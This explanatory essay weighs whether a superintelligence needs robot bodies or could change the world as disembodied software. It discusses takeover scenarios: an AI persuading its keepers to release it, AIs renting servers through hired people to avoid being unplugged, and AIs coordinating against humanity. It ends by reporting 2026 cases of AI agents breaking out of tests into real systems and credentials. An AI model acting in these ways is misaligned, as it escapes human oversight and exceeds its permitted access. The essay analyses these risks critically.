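# Whether a superintelligence needs robots and many agents to change the world, or can act as one system without a body

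## The claim, the opposing claim and the terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Such a mind is still hypothetical, and people who accept that one could exist disagree about how it would affect the physical world. Some hold that it could change little unless it acted through a large number of robots, each about as intelligent as a person. Others hold that a single system, or a network of programs, could change just as much through computation, messages, money, people it hired or persuaded, and machines already in factories and power stations. The two views therefore differ on how much the number of capable robots in the world would limit what a superintelligence could do.

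Suppose a highly capable program in a data centre has one goal, to build a road bridge across a particular river. It can produce the drawings, load calculations and schedule. But it has no steel, crane, land or building permit, and it has data on what lies under the river bed only if someone has already drilled there and put the results where it can read them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses four things besides intelligence that shape a system's power: agency, resources, authority and coordination. The bridge requires all four. Agency concerns how a system selects and carries out actions. A model that answers single questions has little agency, but the same model has more once the surrounding software gives it memory and tools and lets it keep working. Resources include computing power, data, money and other people's help. Authority is the right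 to decide, so a program that can sign a contract may have more power than an equally intelligent one that can only recommend a contractor. Coordination matters because surveyors, steelworks, hauliers and inspectors have to fit their work together.

Sienicki and Sienicki write effective power as a function, *P* = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*), where *c* is cognitive capability, *a* autonomy, *r* access to resources, *d* delegated authority, *k* coordination, and *η* the institutions and controls around the system. They leave *F* unspecified and do not require every factor to be present, so the formula can serve as a checklist but can't be used to calculate power. The factors do not include a body. A transport minister can likewise have a bridge built without lifting any steel, but someone or something must lift it. The dispute is over whether a superintelligence could rely on paid human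 workers for such physical work or would need machines of its own.

### Effectors and embodiment

An effector is anything through which a mind alters the world outside it, such as a limb, a robot, a network connection, a message or a person who follows instructions. The physician Sotos (2021) uses the word in this wide sense in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, and counts speech as an effector partly because patients with locked-in syndrome lose most of their ability to produce words as well as to move. By this definition, a program with an email account already has an effector, so the claim that a system has no robots is much weaker than the claim that it cannot act.

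"Embodiment" covers two claims that people often confuse. Embodiment for learning means that intelligence can arise only in something that senses and moves in the physical world. Embodiment for acting means that an intelligence, once it exists, needs to control physical bodies to have large effects. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) groups both ideas under "physical AI", which includes machines that perceive and act through sensors and actuators and machines that become more intelligent through exploration, experiment and feedback.

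The claim that an AI needs a body to learn could be true without the claim that it needs one to act, and vice versa. The Technium's *The Need For a Body*, an essay that on the whole favours embodied machines, describes the possibility that an AI needs a body only once, to learn cause and effect, and that what it learned could then be transferred to minds without bodies. The first claim would then be true, but it would not support the second. Conversely, a program that had learned everything from text might still achieve nothing important until somebody gave it machines. Evidence that robots pick up physical common sense faster than text-trained models therefore does not show that a finished system needs robots to act.

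*Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that having a body, or moving one through space, does not amount to embodiment. On its account, an embodied thing continually negotiates the function, design and integrity of its own body, as living things do when they resist destruction. A program that cannot move might then, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. This may be a good account of minds, but it does not help answer whether a superintelligence needs robots to do physical work. For that question, it is enough to define a body as a physical machine with sensors and actuators under the system's control.

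### The claim as a chain of premises

The case for many robots rarely appears as a single argument. The argument below is reconstructed from several authors, none of whom defends all of it.

0. Intelligence arises only in a body.
1. A mind changes the world only through effectors.
2. Existing machines and people are not enough for the largest changes.
3. Thinking cannot replace physical trial.
4. A superintelligence therefore needs many bodies of its own.
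5. Each of those bodies must carry roughly human intelligence.
6. A population of such bodies is not one centralised system.

Premise 0 is that a mind needs a body to learn. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen defends it in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), while *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) denies it. Premises 1 to 6 concern a mind that already exists, so they could all hold even if premise 0 were false. Premise 0 would not rule out a superintelligence even if it were true, because people can train AI systems in robot bodies.

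Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Sotos points out that an intelligence that cannot communicate or manipulate anything outside itself cannot affect human lives, however clever or malevolent it is. But messages and obedient people count as effectors, so the premise does not by itself support the claim that a superintelligence needs robots.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk with the same title as Bostrom's book, argues for something close to this premise with a story about the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost wholly paralysed, wanting to get a cat into its carrier. However well he understands cats, he can do nothing if this one refuses. The talk claims that an AI on a server would start in the same position and would have to get what it wanted by talking to people. The analogy has a weakness, because people, unlike cats,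 can read contracts and accept payment. The talk's answer is that if the gap in intelligence were big enough, a machine might understand people no better than people understand cats. That is possible, but it is a guess, because nobody has observed such a machine.

The same talk then pits the cat against Albert Einstein, a physically stronger opponent, and supposes that he might still fail to beat it. It also describes the Australian soldiers who failed to defeat a population of emus in the 1930s, despite having trucks and machine guns. If these stories prove anything, it is that intelligence can fail even with a body. That is a more general scepticism about intelligence than the one in the chain, where a superintelligence with enough robots would succeed.

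The bridge example illustrates premise 3. A designer can compute the stress in a girder from known physics, but somebody has to drill into the river bed to learn whether it will bear the piers. Sotos makes a related point that if a plan requires more objects than currently exist, no amount of intelligence can produce them instantly, and people can frustrate the plan in the meantime. Both points concern time and physical contact with matter, but neither establishes who must do the work, because a hired drilling crew can collect the samples as well as a robot can. Premise 3 therefore leads to premise 4 only together with premise 2.

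Premises 1 to 3 together don't establish premise 4. They imply that the system would need more or better effectors than the world now offers, which might be factories, leased laboratories or a larger hired workforce. *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, a blog post prompted by the forecast *AI 2027*, makes the stronger claim that embodied AI is the difference between human autonomy and total AI control. Its author finds embodied AI easiest to picture as walking robots.

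Premise 5 depends on how much thinking has to happen inside each machine. A sub-agent is a part of a larger system that perceives, plans and acts on its own within its assigned task. A local controller is a program in or near a machine that handles the machine's fast movements and reflexes but does not plan. Premise 5 requires something like a sub-agent of human ability in every body. If local controllers are enough for most bodies, premise 5 is false, but premise 4 is unaffected. The Technium comes closest to supporting premise 5. It predicts that the AIs people work alongside will have bodies able to navigate the world on their own. But that prediction is about useful colleagues, and a machine that pours concrete on a closed site may need far less autonomy.

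Premise 6 does not follow from premise 5 without a further step, because intelligent individuals can serve a common command, as soldiers do.

### The opposing picture

The rival view also starts from premise 1, but concludes that one mind, or a network of programs, could change the world through information channels. It could read and write messages, earn and spend money, hire or persuade people, and send instructions to equipment that computers already run. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, begins with the objection that such a system would be "just one program, sitting in a supercomputer somewhere". It supports the objection with the analogy that human civilisation dominates lions, but a single human who lands among lions with nothing to build from will die. It replies that a lone superintelligence would be in a different position, because it could use all of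 civilisation and its technology.

Bostrom's list of what a superintelligence would need does not include a body. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of his sixth chapter, gives six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Each counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A good part of the disagreement about bodies may be about whether any system could meet that standard.

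What a superintelligence could do physically without a body depends on how much of the world's machinery software already controls. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who argues that the Earth of the 2020s has an unprecedented stock of technological "dry powder", meaning machines and infrastructure controlled by easily reprogrammable devices. What a superintelligence could do through people depends on persuasion and pay. *Superintelligence FAQ* cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who it says turned one post to an internet forum into a fortune of billions. The example shows that a message can have enormous effects, but it is a single success chosen in hindsight, and it doesn't show how many equally clever posts came to nothing.

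Sienicki and Sienicki make the more cautious claim that a robotic body is one of several channels of influence, along with software interfaces, networks, organisations and human operators. They cite experiments in which language models learned to call external tools, but add that these results do not show that the models have unrestricted autonomy or can reliably operate critical infrastructure.

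The embodiment claim and its rival both assume that a superintelligence with the right effectors would prevail. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions this in a review of Bostrom that the reading group quotes. Bostrom reasons that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular power. Davis answers that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect, so a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, bigger but not in charge. One participant in the group's discussion observed that Stone Age humans had nonetheless spread across the planet, as chimpanzees never did. Davis's point still counts against inferring power directly from intelligence.

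Robots could still matter on the rival view. In the scenario in *Superintelligence FAQ*, the system gets the resources for its own industrial base by bargaining. Both sides can therefore expect a future full of machines and still disagree about whether a superintelligence needs those machines before it can have large effects, or could have large effects first and acquire the machines through them.

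### Bodies and centralisation

A system is centralised if one place or process makes its decisions, wherever the parts that act on the world are, and distributed if many communicating parts make them, with or without a common command. Having a body and being centralised are independent properties, though writers on both sides tend to picture a disembodied mind as a single system and an embodied one as many agents.

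| | Centralised | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Has bodies of its own | A lone robot, or a robot fleet under one controller | A robot fleet in which each machine plans for itself and negotiates with the others |
| Has no body of its own | One program in a data centre | A network of programs on many computers |

The robot fleet under one controller matters most for the argument because it can have any number of bodies but only one decision-maker. If such a fleet could do the work, premise 4 would be true and premise 6 would not apply. Counting bodies is also difficult because The Technium allows for an AI whose one body spreads over many machines with thousands of sensors.

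A network of programs can be hard to switch off even if it has no robots. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that when several instances of an AI run at once and feed other automated processes, stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the rest depend on it or somebody can interrupt them too.

Two of Bostrom's terms span categories in the table. A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which may be one mind or many well-coordinated minds. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that the whole far outperforms any human or existing group.

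### Three meanings of "changing the world"

Much of the argument over whether a superintelligence needs a body is confused because the two sides have different achievements in mind. A system might cause large effects, take lasting control, or survive without people, and each requires different means.

A system may need only one working channel, for a short time, to cause large effects. Sienicki and Sienicki note that in a sufficiently vulnerable network, a single consequential action could start failures that continue with no AI active. Anyone who predicts this needs to explain what the action is, how the failures would spread, and which safeguards would fail. Constructive effects, such as building a bridge, usually take longer, but clients get bridges built every year by supplying only money and instructions.

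Lasting control is harder, because the system must go on getting its way after people notice and object. One way to keep control would be to use robots that could overpower people, and *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross* draws its line at such robots. Dependence might be another. Where finance, logistics or medicine rely on an AI-run process and no workable substitute exists, the people in charge may keep the legal right to switch it off but be unable to do so without unacceptable harm. In that case, people would still do the physical work, such as driving cranes and staffing power stations.

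A superintelligence would need the most equipment if it had to survive without people, because no one would be left to replace failed chips or repair fallen power lines. The researcher Ajeya Cotra calls AI systems that could survive this way "self-sufficient AI". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) points out that conservation of energy applies to any intelligence, so one that wants to affect the world needs an energy industry with equipment to extract energy from natural sources. That industry already exists, and people can run it while they are alive and willing, but without them machines would have to do all the work.

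These thresholds describe what the system must be able to do, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki define their endpoints by what people lose: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent human disempowerment. A system could in principle cause human extinction but be unable to survive it, shutting down when the power stations stopped.

Premise 2 is much easier to defend for some thresholds than for others. It is hard to defend for large effects, because existing people and machines already build so much on instruction. For survival without people, half of it is true by definition, since there are no people, but it is still an open question whether machines could take over their work. Lasting control is the contested case, because it depends on how long people would keep cooperating with a system they might prefer to stop.

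## Whether intelligence needs a body in order to arise

Heylighen defended premise 0 in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose own concern was safety. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) asked how people could examine a machine more intelligent than themselves before giving it access to the world. A machine with a physical body might compete with people for space and energy, or hurt them. He therefore proposed creating the first such systems in virtual worlds that exist only inside a computer, where the systems could act freely while their makers watched. In an earlier talk, according to the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he called direct programming "really hard" and learning "still hard", and thought simulated evolution was the most likely to work.

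Chalmers admitted that nobody could make a simulated world leakproof. Even watching it lets information out, and a superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out how to persuade its keepers to release it. He still thought this method was safer for early systems than building robots, provided that people did not talk to the systems and gave them as little information about humanity as possible. Withholding that information would make learning much harder, because a system without human texts would have to work everything out from its simulated surroundings. The developers of today's language models did nearly the opposite and began by training them on human texts.

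The inhabitants of a virtual world would have simulated bodies. In one design Chalmers describes, one process simulates a simple physics and others run the minds. A mind that examined its simulated body would find no brain in it, and would probably conclude that mind and matter are separate. Heylighen called this arrangement a brain in a vat, but these minds would have a simulated world to interact with, so his objection depends on whether they could learn from it what they would learn from the real one.

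### Heylighen's objection

Heylighen works in cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, he argues that intelligence is rooted in a rich, continuous exchange between the senses, movement and the outside world. On this account, an intelligent creature seldom works out a complete solution before acting. It acts, notices that the result is slightly wrong, and corrects it. For example, a crane operator lowering a girder onto a bridge pier has to correct for gusts of wind that she couldn't have predicted from any drawing. A mind in a closed simulation would also have errors to correct, but only the kinds its designers had thought to make possible.

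Heylighen also thought that acquiring knowledge would be a bottleneck for AI, because the world contains far more detail than anyone can type into a program. Engineers had already run into this problem with expert systems, which answered questions in a narrow field by applying rules that specialists had supplied. Collecting the rules took a long time, and the programs failed on cases the rules did not cover. He expected a stand-alone AI to become at best a sophisticated expert system.

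He also argued that a mind needs values to tell better results from worse ones, and that people acquire theirs through experiences such as getting hungry, hurting themselves, and winning or losing the approval of others. A program without such experiences would lack this guidance, which he expected would slow its attempts to improve itself.

Finally, he argued that self-improvement in a closed system would level off, illustrating this with repeated square roots. Starting from 100, the sequence runs 10, 3.16, 1.78 and so on towards 1. Each step applies the same operation to the previous result, much as a self-improving program would apply its intelligence to itself, and the changes shrink towards zero.

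The example proves that a process can be applied repeatedly to its own output without growing without limit, but not that self-improvement behaves this way, because the result depends on the choice of the square root. Squaring is just as recursive, and it takes 100 to 10,000, then to 100 million, and so on without limit. Deciding which operation self-improvement resembles would require evidence, which the arithmetic doesn't provide, about how a designer's intelligence relates to the intelligence of what it designs.

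A process that levels off may also do so at a level high enough to matter a great deal. Suppose that Heylighen's numbers were the factors by which each generation improved on the last, so that the gains were 100-fold, then 10-fold, then 3.16-fold. The total improvement would approach 100^(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which is 100², or 10,000 times the starting level. Chalmers had considered diminishing returns in 2010 and thought them perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind. His illustration levels off much lower, with a 10% gain leading to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total gain of about 21%.

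Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responds to a similar objection from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had pointed out that a series of exponentially shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replies that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least some fixed amount, so anyone who expects shrinking gains is rejecting his premise rather than his logic. The premise rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He does not claim to have proved this, and is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators examined it. Heylighen and Chalmers therefore each assumed the pattern of gains his argument needed. Heylighen's objection also applies only to a system that takes in nothing new from outside, which few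 people want to build.

Chalmers replies that if intelligence requires a body and a culture, developers can give an AI both, either by putting it in a robot among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings along with its brain. He grants that the second option would take more resources than simulating a brain alone, and his rough estimate of how long brain emulation might take includes an extra century for embodiment and interaction with an environment. He answers Heylighen's worry about values in the same way. Heylighen's only reason for it was that values need a rich environment, so it does not apply to an AI that has one.

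This seems to me<br>

an adequate defence of the possibility of superintelligence, but a weaker defence of the virtual world as a place to raise one. A simulation teaches only the physics that somebody put into it. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, cites work by Peng and colleagues, who randomly varied a simulation's physics while training control programs for robots and found that the programs still transferred imperfectly to real machines. Their result concerns movement, however, and reasoning learned in a simulation might transfer better or worse.

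### Brooks, Moravec and the route evolution took

Heylighen's view has roots in robotics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligence emerges when sensors and motors interact with an environment, and that researchers who tried to build it from symbolic reasoning alone had chosen the wrong method. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026) quotes his school's slogan, "the world is its own best model". A robot that keeps looking at the floor does not need a stored map, which would be wrong as soon as somebody moved a chair. Brooks concluded that perception and action were essential and that internal models were at most a convenience.

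Another roboticist, Hans Moravec, noted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He explained that natural selection had worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract reasoning for only a short time, so the skills that feel effortless to people depend on the most biological machinery.

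Supporters of embodiment often cite Moravec's paradox because it suggests that reasoning is a thin layer on top of bodily skill. But the paradox also counts against premise 0, since a computer that wins at draughts and cannot cross a room has some reasoning ability without the bodily skill. Reasoning evolved in creatures that could already move, which shows one route to intelligence but does not rule out others. The paradox is better evidence that capable robots will be hard to build than that intelligence needs a body.

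### What machines have learned from text and pictures

Heylighen published his paper before large language models existed. By 2026, models that learned mainly from text and images could hold conversations, write working software and answer questions in most academic subjects. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) favour embodiment but say that language models match or exceed human performance on diverse language tasks. They add that the models remain fragile and can fail when a task changes in minor ways that people handle easily.

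Language models got round much of the knowledge bottleneck by learning to predict text that people had written for other reasons. Unlike with the old expert systems, nobody supplied rules for each field. Heylighen's forecast was therefore wrong, at least about breadth. Chalmers's bet on simulated evolution has also been wrong so far, because the method that worked was learning, which he had called hard.

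Heylighen could still fairly reply that the people who wrote the text had bodies. They burned their fingers and wrote that fire is hot, and a model that connects "fire" with "heat" is using what they learned. One could say that billions of people did the embodied learning and that the models inherited a written record of it. This supports a weak version of premise 0, that somebody must have had a body at some stage, but the version in the chain requires the machine itself to have had one.

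How much bodily experience gets into the written record is partly an empirical question. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects which other words tend to appear near it. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found correlations between embeddings and human perceptual and bodily experience. It also presents a model that uses the embeddings of more than 34,000 words to predict how people rate each word on 11 sensory and motor dimensions. These correlations show that text carries traces of bodily experience, but not that a language model feels anything.

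*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares language models to people born blind, who learn what animals look like largely from language. Blind people's knowledge agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions but diverges on colour. On this account, text conveys how concepts relate to one another but loses whatever the learner would have to perceive directly. The comparison makes language models look somewhat more capable than they are, because blind people can also connect words to what they touch and hear, and to a lifetime of moving among objects.

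The gaps do show in physical tasks. *Embodied GPT-5.1* describes models of that generation as excellent at reasoning about meaning and breaking tasks into steps, but prone to overlook physical constraints and slow to adapt to feedback. Bakshi, a lawyer who surveys several disciplines, observes that even the models that now steer robots get their idea of "cup" or "gently" mainly from text and captioned images, and only afterwards train on robot movements. He calls this an inversion of human development and considers it a shortcoming, though he accepts that the robot training is a real advance. If concepts could form only through a body, the concepts a system first acquired from language should have been useless for steering a robot.

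### Where the disagreement stands

Much of the current argument concerns grounding, the connection between a symbol and what it refers to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem in 1990 with the example of a Chinese dictionary that defines each word only in other Chinese words. A reader who knows no Chinese could look up words in it forever without learning what any of them means.

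Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan, in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that intelligence needs grounding in an environment but deny that it needs a body. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction does not require grounding, since language models predict text well without it. The other three require an environment that responds consistently to the agent's actions, so that the agent can tell good outcomes from bad and see what its actions change. That environment can be digital. For example, programs without bodies taught themselves chess and Go by playing games whose rules reliably penalized mistakes.

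They do expect AI to arise first from embodiment in practice, because a rich enough simulated environment is so hard to build. They also concede that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That reply depends heavily on their definition of intelligence. By their standard, a system could be intelligent and still be poor at judging whether a temporary support will hold a bridge deck, unless it could make up for the missing intuition by calculation.

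Fellous and colleagues disagree, hypothesising that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. The conflict is partly over definitions. They count physical, biological and simulated systems as embodied, while Ma and Narayanan reserve the word for presence in the physical world. An agent that grew up in a realistic simulation would therefore be embodied only by the first definition. The main argument of Fellous and colleagues is that every agent people agree is intelligent has a body. That is true, but those agents also share an evolutionary history and a metabolism, so the observation doesn't establish that intelligence needs any of these features. They also suggest that language models may already show simulated general intelligence, and that a body may be the key to actual general intelligence. This distinction matters for an AI's effects on the world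 only if simulated intelligence performs worse.

A more moderate position is that a body adds something language lacks, but that not all intelligence requires one. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) draws on evidence that the brain's language system extracts fairly shallow meanings, while other specialised systems build models of minds, objects and places. The paper accepts that the statistics of language carry a lot of meaning, but argues that human understanding requires far more. It also questions whether understanding always rests on the senses and movement. If the paper is right, a text-trained machine might need further structures, and a body would be one way to acquire some of them.

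In *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), the developmental roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer rejects the general question of whether intelligence needs a body. He says that a body is central for some organisms in some environments and less so for others, because each intelligence suits the problems it has to solve. On his view, a system that proves theorems would have less use for a body than one that manages a building site. He also predicted that a system without a humanlike body would have great difficulty understanding language as humans do. Language models have since become fluent, but whether they understand language in the same way remains open.

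The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks machines can't learn enough from text alone. He argues for learned world models, which are internal models that a machine uses to predict what will happen next and what its own actions would change. Ma and Narayanan place his 2022 proposal in a middle camp, where agents build such models by interacting with simulated physics. Much of the learning he proposes comes from observation, such as watching video and predicting what follows, and a camera can supply the video without a robot. If LeCun is right, today's language models lack important experience of how the world behaves, but a body is only one source of that experience.

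The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that no algorithm can be a true agent. Living things make and maintain themselves, so they have their own goal of staying alive, while an algorithm gets its goals from outside. He uses "embodiment" to mean that the physical and the symbolic are inseparable in an organism. Computers keep software and hardware as far apart as possible, and putting an algorithm in a robot would not change that. His argument therefore doesn't support the claim that a superintelligence would need many robots, since he thinks that superintelligence is a myth and that robots would not turn software into an agent. He does accept that algorithms may outperform people at particular tasks. A program pursuing a goal that someone else gave it could still have large effects, whether or not it is an agent.

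### How many bodies the premise would require

If premise 0 is true and no machine can become intelligent without a body, some system would have to learn in one. That system could be a single robot or, according to Chalmers and to Fellous and colleagues, a simulated creature in a simulated environment. Engineers can copy the files that store what a program has learned, so later systems would not have to repeat the first one's learning in a body.

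Kevin Kelly reports this possibility in The Technium. He compares a mind that has dropped its body to a person living on as a severed head, and doubts that a human mind in that state would stay sane for long. His doubt is reasonable for people, whose brains evolved to run bodies, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a machine with a different history.

There are two better reasons to doubt that one body, used once, would be enough. First, what a system learns may be specific to the body it learned with, and Fellous and colleagues stress that efficient bodies and their controllers develop together. Second, if intelligence consists of correcting errors continuously, as Heylighen thinks, a superintelligence would have to keep sensing and acting to remain intelligent. But it could do so through cameras, instruments, experiments that people ran for it, or one robot in a laboratory.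 Heylighen concluded that superhuman intelligence would emerge from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which gives little support to the idea that it needs a robot workforce. A robot that learned about gravity by dropping cups would satisfy premise 0 even if it could not lift a girder.

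## What software can change without a body of its own

Sotos bases his whole argument on premise 1, that a mind changes the world only through effectors. He calls anything with some degree of intelligence a "central system" and its effectors "peripheral systems". He concludes that the danger lies in the peripheral systems, because a mind without them would be harmless.

He even counts an asteroid as a peripheral system with no intelligence behind it. This stretches the term, since nothing is using the asteroid. His example of words as a peripheral system is Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped start the American Revolution. If a program could act only by writing, its effects would likewise depend on who read its words and what those readers could do.

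Sotos's main example is Joseph Stalin. Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, but it was connected to the Soviet security apparatus, which he used to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos argues that the same brain in Switzerland could not have done this.

That seems right about 1937, but Stalin had spent years gaining control of the apparatus, largely through meetings, appointments and speeches. Lenin was in Switzerland at the start of 1917, with little to act through except his writing and his contacts, and by November he headed the Russian government. His case shows that the peripheral systems a mind has now can be a poor guide to those it will have in a year. It doesn't show that words are enough, because he had to travel to Petrograd and other people had already overthrown the tsar.

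Sotos expects a new superintelligence to start with only the peripheral systems that already exist. He thinks these would be enough to end civilisation, because people already control several that could, including nuclear weapons. He therefore rejects premise 2 in the case of destruction, since it holds that existing machines and people are not enough. He proposes making the peripheral systems harder for anyone or anything to misuse. The United States has worked for decades on controls that stop unauthorised people from launching nuclear weapons. He calls these controls inevitably flawed, but they have worked so far. The systems that supply food, water and energy are connected to the Internet without similar protection.

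### One more actor among thousands

Sotos then asks how much danger a superintelligence would add to the danger that people already pose. Suppose that *N* people are able to end civilisation, and that each has the same probability *P* of doing so in any year, independently of the others. Civilisation gets through one year with probability (1 − *P*)^*N*, and through *t* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Nt*). Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time:

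*t* = ln(0.5) / (*N* ln(1 − *P*))

With 3,000 such people and a *P* of one in a million, the median is 231 years, and one more person with the same *P* shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and one more person shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly proportional to 1/*N*², because a larger *N* means both a shorter median and a smaller share of the risk from each person. Sotos infers that the first superintelligence might matter no more than the 3,001st person.

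The inference depends on the machine being about as dangerous as one person, but Sotos also considers more dangerous machines. One that is 100 times as dangerous would be equivalent to 100 extra people, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event", though by his formula it would shorten the median by about seven years. He treats a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation every year as equivalent to 50,000 extra people. Adding that machine to the original 3,000 people cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. Nearly all of the danger then comes from the machine, which contributes 5 percentage points of risk a year, compared with about 0.3 from the people.

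| People able to end civilisation | Median with no machine | Loss from a machine as dangerous as one person | Median with a machine at *P* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 12.8 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | under 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 300,000 | 2.3 years | about 4 minutes | 2.0 years |

The dangerous machine makes little difference only in the last row, where people would probably end civilisation within about two years without it. Sotos's conclusion therefore depends on how many capable people exist. He replies that a world with 50,000 such people is closer and more likely than software with the goal of killing everyone. He may be right, but the formula provides no evidence for this forecast about people.

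Sotos's 5% a year is deliberately high. In a 2008 survey, researchers gave 5% odds that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100, and Sotos applied those odds to each year rather than to the whole 92 years. Spread evenly, the survey figure is about 0.06% a year. At that rate, a single actor would still lower the median by 36 years, from 231 to about 195. The survey figure also allowed for the chance that nobody would build a superintelligence by 2100, so the researchers must have thought the risk from one that did exist was higher than 5%.

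Sotos also points out that if people alone had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a murderous machine could add at most one percentage point to the risk. With his own starting figures, however, the 3,000 people have only about a 6% chance of doing so in that time, so the machine could add up to about 94 points.

The assumption of independence is harder to fix. A superintelligence could change how dangerous other people are without doing anything destructive itself. If it made each of the 3,000 people twice as likely to end civilisation, the median would halve to about 116 years. It could also lengthen the median by helping people guard against one another. Sotos worries most about people working with "savant" software, which far exceeds human ability in only one or a few fields. Such software matters because it changes *N* and *P*, which the calculation treats as fixed.

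Finally, the formula counts only the end of civilisation, so a machine that took lasting control and kept everything running would not shorten the median. Sotos's calculation is therefore useful for comparing sources of destruction, but of little use for judging how much else a system without a body could change.

### The dictator and the other planet

*Memetic Judo #2*, an online article, addresses the objection that an AI without a body is harmless. It credits Karl von Wendt with the reply that if an AI could not significantly change the world without a body, neither could a human dictator, who could not invade another country on his own.

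A dictator's own body contributes almost nothing to an invasion he orders, which counts against the view that a mind must supply the muscle itself. But the invasion still needs a great many bodies, which the army supplies. The comparison also leaves out the hardest part, which is getting people to obey. A dictator already has officers and officials who obey him, partly because each expects the others to obey and fears being the exception. A new program has no such position, and people who learned that it was giving the orders might feel free to ignore them.

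*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI to a crime boss who runs an empire from prison. Most such bosses built their organisations while they were free, so the example doesn't show that someone could build one from prison. The page's more useful claim is that an AI with Internet access could do anything a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer. That is a reasonable lower limit for a system with human skills. Remote workers already design bridges, for example, although workers on site pour the foundations.

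In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. The comparison does not assume an existing chain of command. He thinks everyone should worry about these people, and so should worry about a comparable population of AIs.

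He needs large numbers of copies because he assumes each has only human-level ability. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates and assuming the first such system arrives around 2036, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do what a remote worker can do, and their earnings could pay for more hardware and more copies.

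The comparison fails because the AIs would run on chips in buildings on Earth, with electricity that people supply. People on another planet would have their own food, electricity and factories, and nobody on Earth could switch them off. Karnofsky concedes that people could unplug the servers and that this would make things harder for the AIs. But he expects a large population of them to find a way around this, for example by recruiting people to rent property and servers for them, and he thinks a fairly modest amount of property could house a great many copies.

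That last step needs more support than Karnofsky gives it. He estimates that running several hundred million copies would take as much computing power as training the first one, and a site on that scale would be hard to hide. He expects the AIs to find ways of running on much less, but how much less is a guess. The other planet also has a united population, whereas different companies would run the AIs for different purposes. Karnofsky deals with this by assuming from the start that the AIs coordinate against people.

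Both comparisons answer the claim that a mind without a body can do nothing, but each has a weakness. The dictator already commands people and machines, and the comparison doesn't explain how a program would gain that command. The people on the other planet start with no command of anything, but they have a safe home that a program would lack. For any stronger claim, it is better to look at what programs have reached.

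### What AI agents reached in 2026

Several AI agents got into real computer systems in 2026 without their developers intending it. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a task. In July, Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

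Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the Internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Three organisations were affected across the six runs, one of them in four runs. In those four, the model reached login credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious effect. In another run, code the model had written ran on 15 real systems, and the model then reached further systems at a security company it had not set out to attack.

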